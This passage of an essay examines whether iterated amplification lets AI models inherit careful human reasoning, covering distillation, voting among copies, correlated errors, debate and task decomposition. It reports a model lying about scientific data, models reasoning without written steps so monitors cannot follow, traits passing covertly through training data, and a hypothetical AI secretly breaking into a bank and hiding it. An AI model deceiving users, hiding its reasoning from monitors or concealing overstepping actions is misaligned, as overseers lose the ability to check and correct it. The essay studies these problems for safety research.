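Iterated amplification usually starts from one person, and the theory covers that case too. If the person knows the right answer and sometimes slips at random, a model trained on their answers can avoid the slips. It can't avoid a mistake the person makes nearly every time, such as misreading a certain contract clause, and at low temperature it will make that mistake even more often. Training on a group of people with different specialities offers a further gain, which copies of one person can't provide. If one chess player is good at openings but plays endgames randomly, and another is the reverse, the model can learn openings from the first and endgames from the second.

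Low temperature also harms calibration because it hides disagreement among players. The model plays a move that 60% of players prefer as consistently as one that 99% prefer.

The theory assumes that the model meets the same kinds of situation in use as in training, and the leap-year model failed when this assumption didn't hold. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, only of "denoising of errors". The study supports a modest form of the premise, that imitation keeps what a person reliably knows and drops some of their occasional mistakes.

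### Traits that travel with the answers

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a student model on these sequences, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the trait anyway, and when asked about its favourite animal, it gave replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

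This matters for the premise about distillation because engineers who read every line of such training data would find nothing wrong with it. If a liking for cats can pass through lists of numbers, a tendency to overconfidence might pass through correct answers. Good habits could pass the same way, but the engineers couldn't tell from the data which habits the model had picked up. Extending the result from animal preferences to habits of reasoning is a guess, because a liking for an animal is much simpler than a way of handling evidence.

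Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. If LoRA causes the effect, engineers may be able to avoid it by fine-tuning in another way. The explanation may not extend to the GPT models, however, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights.

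### Rewarding results

Imitation at least penalises a model for departing from what the person would write, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for results. Developers now commonly use both. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), they usually fine-tune a model on long examples of written reasoning first, then apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check.

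The person in the earlier example never reports a figure without tracing its source. If the training examples include the tracing, imitation penalises the model for leaving it out. Once the reward depends only on whether the final figure is right, a model that skips the check and gets the figure right gets the same reward as one that checks. Where unchecked figures are often wrong, reinforcement learning will favour checking. The model then keeps the habit because checking earns more reward on the training tasks, which would be true whether or not the person had the habit.

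Rewarding a model for correct answers can remove mistakes that the person it imitates makes every time, which imitation can't do. But somebody has to know the correct answers, and many real tasks have no answer that a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites mixed evidence on whether the gains spread to such tasks. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields better than fine-tuning on examples did. Cheng and colleagues found that the spread was uneven and that rarer tasks needed more training data.

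The written reasoning can also stop resembling anything a person would write. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes OpenAI's o3 model as it decided to lie about scientific data: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more orderly case, in which a later OpenAI model developed a compact algebraic notation while working out the rules of unfamiliar games. Mathematicians invent notation all the time, and doing so is often a sign of good reasoning. But a model that invents its own is no longer following a human example, and its overseers have to learn the notation before they can check the work.

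OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scored models by how well a second model could catch their misbehaviour without raising false alarms. It found that longer written reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models it examined. This is good news for oversight but only partly relevant to what models inherit from human reasoning, because a monitor can spot a plan to cheat even in reasoning that no human would have produced.

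Written reasoning has become a weaker guide with more recent models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6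 Astra.

A model that can do much of its reasoning without writing it down could solve a problem in its own way and then write out the steps a person would have taken. Its answer and written steps would match the person's without showing how the model found the answer. Earlier models could do little without written steps, so they had to do much of their reasoning on any hard problem in writing. Current models depend less on written steps, so a close match with a person's written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model reasons as the person does.

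Reinforcement learning is only part of the reason that models show less of their reasoning. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers, who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, linked the decline to greater capability, architectural changes, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such architectural change, which lets a model compute for longer before it writes each piece of its reasoning. A developer who trained only on human examples would therefore still have to deal with reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

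### Predicting one's own amplified answers

In iterated amplification, the model learns to predict what a person will say after consulting the model, so its own answers help determine what counts as correct. Ordinary imitation doesn't have this difficulty. A chess model, for example, has no effect on the games it learns from.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on some type of question the person adopts the assistant's answer with probability w, and otherwise works the answer out independently and gets it right with probability p. Let aₙ be the chance that the model is right after n rounds. If distillation is perfect, then

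aₙ₊₁ = w · aₙ + (1 − w) · p

The gap between the model's accuracy and p is multiplied by w each round. If p = 0.9 and the model starts out always wrong, then after ten rounds it is right about 90% of the time if the person defers half the time, but less than 9% of the time if the person defers 99% of the time. If the person always defers, the model's accuracy never changes.

The engineers might not notice, because when the person always defers, the model predicts the amplified answer perfectly and its training error is zero, however bad its answers are. The person is also likely to defer more as training goes on, because it makes sense to rely more on an assistant that has been right before. By the time the model reaches questions the person could hardly answer alone, w may be high and p low.

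A capable model might also learn to predict where the whole process is heading, several rounds ahead. People do this too. Someone who expects a month of study to convince her that a contract clause is unenforceable has good reason to lean that way already, provided that her conclusion will depend on the law and not on her expectation. A model's forecast, however, can affect the outcome it predicts. If the model answers "unenforceable" now, the person may accept the answer, the next model will learn it, and the forecast will come true. A forecast of "enforceable" might have come true in the same way. Both answers would then satisfy J = R[J], the equation that defines considered judgment, even though only one would be right about the clause.

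The obvious remedy is to keep w low. The engineers could have the person answer a random share of questions without seeing the model's answer and compare the results. This works well on questions that a person can answer alone. On harder ones, the person needs the model's help with the subquestions, so the comparison is only as independent as the answers to those subquestions. The engineers would have to repeat the check on the subquestions, and on their subquestions in turn, until they reached questions that a person can answer alone.

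## Accuracy when the same reasoner is consulted many times

A person will get some of even these questions wrong, and the mistakes can spread up the tree. The obvious defence is to ask several copies of the person each question and compare their answers.

In October 2016, Christiano proposed "reliability amplification", his name for any procedure that turns a reasoner who is usually right into a system that is almost always right. In his version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent goes wrong independently with probability ε, the probability that at least two go wrong is about 3ε², or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. It is more common for just one agent to go wrong, which happens about 3% of the time. Picking at random from all three proposals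 would then select the bad one a third of the time, making the system no more reliable than one agent. The gain therefore depends on whether the two good agents can recognise a good proposal.

The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no question. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of three is right when all three copies are right or exactly two are:

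0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of nine 98.0%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. As n grows, P approaches 1. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions: the voters choose between exactly two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the same formula works against them, and a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

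Most questions in a tree have more than two possible answers. Christiano imagined a reasoner that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, there may be no way to tell which answer is bad, and the error rate stays at 1%. So he wanted the copies to negotiate as well as vote. Negotiating takes time away from the question, and it works only if the copies are about equally able, since a much cleverer agent that has gone wrong might persuade the others. A series of decisions is harder still, because the first choice may commit everyone to a plan that only one agent understands. Christiano expected the procedure to reduce capability somewhat. He hoped that alternating it with ordinary amplification would increase both capability and reliability, which he thought quite plausible but not certain.

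His scheme is meant for random failures. Voting makes failure more likely on a question that nearly every copy gets wrong, and he treated such questions as a separate problem.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Independence is the condition that copies of one person are least likely to meet. To see how much it matters, suppose n copies each estimate some quantity. Let s² be the variance of one copy's error from question to question, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

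s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

More copies shrink only the second term.

| Copies | Variance left if r = 0 | Variance left if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 60.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 60% |

When r is 0.6, averaging an unlimited number of copies reduces the typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance, by less than a quarter. The average of n correlated copies is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r, or about 1.7 here. Even this overstates the benefit, because the formula leaves out any constant bias. If a person underestimates the cost of every building project by 20%, the average of a thousand copies will also be 20% too low.

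Correlation affects voting differently. Suppose three quarters of the questions are easy and each copy gets them right 95% of the time, but gets the hard ones right only 35% of the time. One copy is then right 80% of the time overall, as before. A majority of three is right 81.5% of the time, a majority of five 80.8%, and a very large vote only 75%, because it gets every hard question wrong. If each copy were instead right 60% of the time on hard questions, the copies' errors would still be correlated, but a large enough vote would get nearly everything right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a very large vote is the probability that whatever the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If that never happens, correlation only slows the rise in accuracy as voters are added.

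Copies of one person had the same teachers, read the same books and have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they start from the same state of mind and read the same question, they may well write the same answer word for word. They can differ only through chance, such as which example comes to mind first.

Consulting the same person repeatedly helps less when that person is more skilled. In an experiment reported in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks and estimated how many there were. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging different people's improved it more. In a second experiment, participants first did twelve practice trials with feedback. They became much more accurate, but averaging a person's own estimates no longer helped, because those estimates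 hardly varied. Averaging across people still helped. Careful people are still the better choice for an amplification tree, because their individual estimates are more accurate, but the careful, well-instructed human that iterated amplification calls for leaves little random error for a vote to remove.

### Asking one person again

Psychologists have measured how accurate one person's repeated guesses are. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. One group gave its second guesses straight away and another three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven after registering their plan. The table gives each group's mean squared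 error, which weights large misses heavily.

| Group | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, averaging a person's two guesses gave a small but real improvement over either guess alone, even though second guesses were worse than first ones. Averaging cut the squared error of the first guess by about 8% when people made the second guess immediately. Waiting three weeks raised this to about 18% in the original study but only to 10% in the replication, where the gain was not significantly larger than without the delay by any standard test.

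*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test, based on contests that the Dutch chain Holland Casino ran in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. It also shows how one person's guesses compare with a second person's. Visitors guessed how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a giant transparent champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. The contests drew nearly 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

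Van Dolder and van den Assem asked how many different people's guesses you would need to average to match the accuracy of one person guessing repeatedly. Ten guesses from one person matched guesses from 1.6 to 2.0 people. The researchers projected that unlimited guesses from one person would match guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this came from people getting better at the task as they went along. Without that improvement, unlimited guesses would match those of only about 1.5 people.

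They explain the limit by dividing each person's error into a fixed personal bias and random noise. The variance of the bias was about twice that of the noise, so the correlation r between two guesses by one person was about 2/3. This puts the limit, 1/r, at 1.5 people, which matches the estimate. The correlation fell from above 0.8 for guesses entered together to about 0.5 after several weeks, though people chose when to guess again, so something other than the delay may account for part of the drop. Even if people could wait as long as they liked between guesses, an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been worth slightly less than two people.

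Copies in a tree don't have weeks to forget their earlier answers, but they can be asked to think differently. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig had people date historical events. They then told each person to assume the first date was wrong, think of reasons why, and give another. Averaging the two dates brought people closer to the truth. It would be easy to give every second copy the same instruction.

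The casino data also contain errors that adding a second person doesn't remove. The researchers summarised each year's guesses of the number of chips by their geometric mean, which suits guesses that range over several orders of magnitude. It was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, when more than 160,000 people took part. Replacing copies of one person with copies of many people would remove personal biases but not a bias like this, which many people share.

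### A million steps without a mistake

When errors are random slips, voting among copies can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that errs on 1% of moves would typically go wrong within the first hundred or so.

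The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even then. The copy saw the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. The system kept asking new copies until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, this procedure settles on the right move with probability

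1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini erred less than 1% of the time, so a lead of three was enough, and the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

This is strong evidence that a group of copies can be far more accurate than any one of them. But the task is close to an ideal case. Every move has one correct answer, so votes are easy to count. A copy needs to know only the current position, and moves are about equally hard however many disks there are. The researchers could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right answers. They also supplied the strategy in the prompt, so they tested the ability to carry out a plan, which they distinguish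 from the insight needed to find one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, copies also voted on how to split up the problem, and the researchers call the results promising.

Even here, the errors were not entirely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. But over the full puzzle, more moves got two wrong votes at the start than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers reduced the problem by throwing away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the copy's reasoning had gone wrong. Repairing badly formatted answers instead let more shared errors through. A single move that most copies got wrong would probably have ruined the run.

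### Votes among language models

On harder questions, such moves are common. Developers often sample several answers from one model and keep the most frequent, a method called self-consistency. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the chance that the vote is right falls to zero with more samples, even as it becomes nearly certain that at least one sample is right. Low temperature had the same effect on the chess models.

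*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often voting makes answers less accurate, using small models on a set of hard science questions. On most of the questions, a vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer. The researchers tested two warning signs that take little compute, the level of agreement among the answers and the model's uncertainty as it wrote, but neither could prevent the harm. Stronger models get more questions right, so voting should harm their accuracy less, but it also has less room to improve it. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt, a second attempt is wasted on most of them.

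Longer reasoning makes a model's samples more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. On open-ended questions, the models gave 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off. Some of this drop occurs because a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers. But the wrong answers also clustered, so agreement among samples became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Weighting votes by various signs of confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

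Engineers can try to make the copies differ by giving them different material to work from. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. One used fixed examples, and the others saw different inputs. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so the variety produced only a small part of the possible gain.

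Using different models is the nearest equivalent to asking a second person, but it helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend has continued, the strongest current models may be poor checks on each other.

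*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this loss in nine models from seven companies, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote among independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. These figures may overstate the models' true error rates, because Kohli took the right answer to be whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagree about such sentences. That concern applies less to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which found the same pattern on legal questions.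 A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Forecasting gives the most direct comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging any number of such models would leave more than three quarters of a single model's error variance. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, described in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), looks more hopeful, since the median forecast of twelve models did about as well as that of 925 people. But the study had only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference, and a crowd of models can match a crowd of people because its members are good forecasters,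 even if combining their forecasts adds little accuracy.

Knowing how errors are correlated can help determine how many votes a committee should require before it accepts an answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculated this threshold using votes from 28 models on four tasks. The best threshold depends on whether a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection, and the method predicted losses well on held-out items. A tree could use such a rule to decide which answers to send back for more work. This would catch questions on which the copies disagree, but miss those they all get wrong in the same way.

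### Errors that every copy makes

A systematic error is one that recurs in the same direction across copies. People make many such errors, apart from the biases that models pick up from human text, and repeating a question doesn't expose them. If a person always misreads a certain kind of contract clause, the tree has to use different questions that don't depend on that judgment, such as what the clause would require in a particular case.

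In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving suggested how to build this into an oversight method. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debates he considers, one AI system, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, tries to refute it, and their arguments are reduced to small questions for a human to answer. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones the human gets wrong and replace the answers with whatever he likes.

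Suppose Alice claims that a contract is enforceable, and her whole case depends on the human's reading of one sentence. Bob marks the question of how to read that sentence, reverses the human's answer and wins. Alice can win only if her case would survive errors in the worst possible places, for instance because several other clauses support the same conclusion. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when such a case exists. He is less sure about debaters with realistic limits, who can only mark groups of questions they can describe.

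Bob also has to apply his rule consistently, but a complete list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises, resetting him every time. The system can test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to predict which judgments will matter before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to make that practical.

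The larger difficulty is deciding which questions ε is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the questions people ordinarily face, a human could be right 99% of the time and still fail, because skilled debaters might steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall in the remaining 1%. If it is a fraction of all possible questions, one of Irving's readers pointed out, the questions that bear on any one claim are such a tiny share that Bob could mark every one of them and stay within his limit, and Alice could hardly ever win. Measuring ε on the questions that come up in debates avoids both problems, and Irving notes that the designers can find those questions by watching trained debaters. But then the designers have to assume that the human is nearly always right on questions chosen by the debaters, some of whom may be looking for the human's mistakes.

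The same reader asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. One person replied that teams of experts could be given more time to answer a sample of them, and the results compared. They also suggested raising ε until the method can no longer do useful work and then lowering it slightly, but conceded that this chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The expert comparison would reveal mistakes that the experts don't share, but it could miss those they do. In the 2015 casino contest, a typical player who guessed far too high could have checked with thousands of others and found that they mostly agreed, while Holland Casino knew the answer because it had counted the chips.

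## Knowledge lost when a question is split into parts

The visitors who guessed wrong at Holland Casino had seen the whole glass, but a copy in a tree often sees only one part of a question, in a message it can read in a few minutes. Voting can make the answers to the parts more reliable, but someone still has to divide the question well and put the answers together. If some of a person's skill depends on seeing the whole question, that skill may be missing from the tree's answer even though every copy has it.

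### Skills that need the whole task

Wei Dai illustrated the problem with translation. A woman who speaks French and English would see at once that "Il a posé un lapin à sa sœur" means that a man stood his sister up. Suppose a tree of her copies translates the sentence one word at a time instead. One copy correctly reports that "posé" means "put", another that "lapin" means "rabbit", and the copy who assembles the pieces writes that a man put a rabbit to his sister. The copies all know the idiom, but they miss it because none of them saw enough of the sentence to recognise it.

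A dictionary of phrases would fix this mistake, but much of what a translator knows isn't in any dictionary, such as how formal a sentence sounds or whether the writer is joking. Christiano describes the general case in *Universality and security amplification*. A person has seen many examples of an input x with the right output f(x), such as English phrases with their French translations, and has learned to predict f. The person may be able to use this knowledge, usually called tacit knowledge, only by looking at a new x and seeing what comes to mind.

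This loss differs in kind from the one in the Mars example, where no copy had the data. Here every copy can translate competently but the tree as a whole cannot, so competence at translation is a counterexample to the tree reading of the inheritance principle. How much this matters depends on how much of good reasoning resembles translation and on how small the pieces are.

### How much each copy sees

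William Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who gets a task in ordinary language, has between fifteen minutes and a day to work on it, and can read as much of the material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set, so copies of the overseer must use pointers to pass anything longer to each other. This restriction protects the overseer from manipulation by leaving fewer messages that could do harm.

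Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ randomly chosen messages would turn a careful person against the task, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that 10⁸ messages correspond to about 10 words of typical English, or 2 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, and that 10³⁰ correspond to about 38 words of typical English, or 7 chosen freely. The sentence about the rabbit might just fit, but the page around it would not.

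A low-bandwidth tree can process a long text even though no worker in it reads a sentence in the ordinary way. Ought's survey of ways to amplify a person describes a worker who sees only a pointer to the question. Opening it reveals two more pointers, one to the first word and one to the rest. Opening the pointer to the first word reveals one pointer to its first letter and another to its remaining letters. With enough workers, the tree can reach every letter of a book this way.

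Saunders points out that because the set of messages is finite, the designers could record the person's response to each one in a table and use the table instead of the person. At 30 seconds per entry, 400 people working full time could fill in a table of 10⁸ responses in about a year. Anyone who doubts that a system could translate a novel or weigh a philosophical argument by consulting such a table any number of times should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

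Christiano's case for small messages actually requires splitting to lose information. In *Universality and security amplification* he measures the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely a person would be to arrive at it when choosing questions at random:

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that the person arrives at Q. He supposes that half the time the person thinks of a bigger question and picks one of its N subquestions. If many bigger questions share a subquestion, the person can reach it in many ways, which makes it simpler than the bigger questions as long as none of them accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their combined probability. With 16 subquestions to a question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about which bigger question it came from.

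In Christiano's example, a copy asked when an event happened can't tell whether the bigger question is about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. This makes little difference when the copy only has to give a date, but it matters a great deal when the copy has to say whether a delay was serious, because the answer depends on who was waiting and why. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was wrong and hoped somebody would improve it. But the argument depends on the copies being unable to reconstruct the bigger question, and the context they lose is often what a competent person would use.

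Saunders concluded that a low-bandwidth system doesn't really learn to reason from humans. People would have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the AI would learn those steps. A careful person's habits would then reach the system only if somebody managed to write them down. He also warned that people would be too optimistic about either version if they combined the evidence for both. The high-bandwidth version is easy to picture and sounds feasible, but Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work. After drawing this distinction, Saunders was more nervous about the approach but still somewhat optimistic that further work would settle the matter.

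### Dai's dilemma

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Dai argued that the trouble with translation extends to the very skill on which a tree depends, that of splitting up a task sensibly. His argument has four steps:

1. To split up a request well, a person has to understand what it means, know how to carry it out, and judge what the user would want.
2. People hold much of this knowledge as they hold a language. They can apply it to a whole task in context but can't spell it out.
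3. If the work of splitting tasks is itself split into small pieces, this knowledge drops out.
4. If the person instead sees whole tasks with their full context, the knowledge comes back, but so does the exposure to manipulation.

The damage in the third step is easy to miss from inside the tree. Dai notes that people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, so a tree that had lost its feel for language would take requests too literally without detecting the mistake. Judging what a user wants is at least as hard to break into steps. When Dai tried to describe how he would do it, he listed building a model of the user from everything he knew about people, using it to interpret the request, and then balancing the request against the user's values and ability to stay in control. He couldn't explain how he did these things.

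Christiano accepted that abilities would disappear and proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway. This would produce what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds, the overseer might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. But the translator learned French from the world, and the system could do the same by reading French books and asking French speakers. It could then store what it learned in whatever form was useful. On this view, the tree has to preserve a sound way of learning from evidence rather than the person's French.

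Christiano asked whether the impoverished overseer is still "universal", meaning that enough copies of it, working together, could become arbitrarily capable. If it is, a giant table of answers to simple questions would be a sufficient core for all reasoning. He thought finding such a core was an important problem in its own right. If amplification works well, he estimated about a 50% chance that its core will be one people understand and a 50% chance that it will be a messy one learned from humans.

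Dai made two objections to relearning. First, the low-level copies in such a system do little except carry out literal instructions, so he didn't see why anyone should use them to learn French, or to learn what users want, when ordinary machine learning could do it directly. Second, the same dilemma returns if the system learns from people outside it. Showing them large pieces of a task risks corrupting them and what the system learns from them, while small pieces won't bring out the knowledge they can't put into words.

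Language models have since learned excellent French from text, which supports Christiano's view that a system can recover this sort of knowledge from outside. But they learned it through pretraining, in the weights of a large network, which is the direct route Dai had in mind. Dai's second objection is weaker for French than for judgments about what a user wants. The books in a library were written before the system existed, so it can't have corrupted their authors, but a particular user's wishes may not be written down anywhere and may have to come from the user.

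Christiano also limited his defense to corrigibility. Dai imagined telling an AI to make some money and finding that it had secretly broken into his bank, because it didn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence, which a capable agent should easily avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if, for example, the AI had hidden the break-in because it knew it would otherwise be corrected. This distinction is reasonable for a theory of alignment. But misjudging what a user would object to is an error of belief, and Christiano gave no reason in his reply to think that a person's good judgment about such things survives when a question is split into parts.

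Another participant suggested that a tree might be competent but insecure if its copies see a lot, and secure but incompetent if they see very little. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make a tree both competent enough and secure enough.

Christiano's best evidence that a tree can rebuild a tacit skill came from a game suggested by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters argue before a judge about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes this, the first says that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and only then may the judge look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify images by working up from the pixels. The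 game suggests that people can break the case for a visual judgment into checkable steps. But the honest debater had seen the whole picture and already knew there was a cat to argue for, while a tree that starts from the pixels also has to find the cat.

### Ideas that no single copy understands

Yudkowsky thought splitting a question would lose more than skills people already have. In 2018 he asked how a tree of copies could arrive at an idea too big for any one of them. He imagined copies who live for a day, start knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose this method because no everyday picture conveys it the way acceleration conveys a second derivative.

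As with the textbook on general relativity, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, each carrying out steps whose purpose it can't see. Yudkowsky compared this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese appears to converse in it by following rules for manipulating symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man inside can't use it to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. Similarly, a copy can't apply its good epistemic habits to reasoning it doesn't understand. Someone who would never accept a shaky proof can't reject one that reaches her as a row of symbols to copy into the next box.

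Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time. He thought the dispute was about how far cognitive work can be divided, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results.

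In another discussion of the same problem, Christiano argued that calculus was a poor counterexample. He said that people can divide anything they can formalise among many copies, because formal statements divide easily, and that intuition mainly helps a person reach conclusions faster. The tree could replace a scientist's flash of insight by searching through a great many candidate ideas, as long as it could recognise a good one. His opponent pictured a scientist who needs a week to absorb earlier copies' work and then vanishes before adding anything. Christiano asked for an example of scientific understanding that short-lived people could not, in principle, divide among themselves.

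His argument is more convincing about keeping an idea than about finding one. Mathematicians used and extended calculus for well over a century before anyone gave it a rigorous foundation, so they relied on an understanding that nobody had fully formalised. A search can make up for missing intuition only if the copies can tell which results are worth keeping, and judging a new mathematical idea may take the same understanding as coming up with it.

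### Finding where to cut

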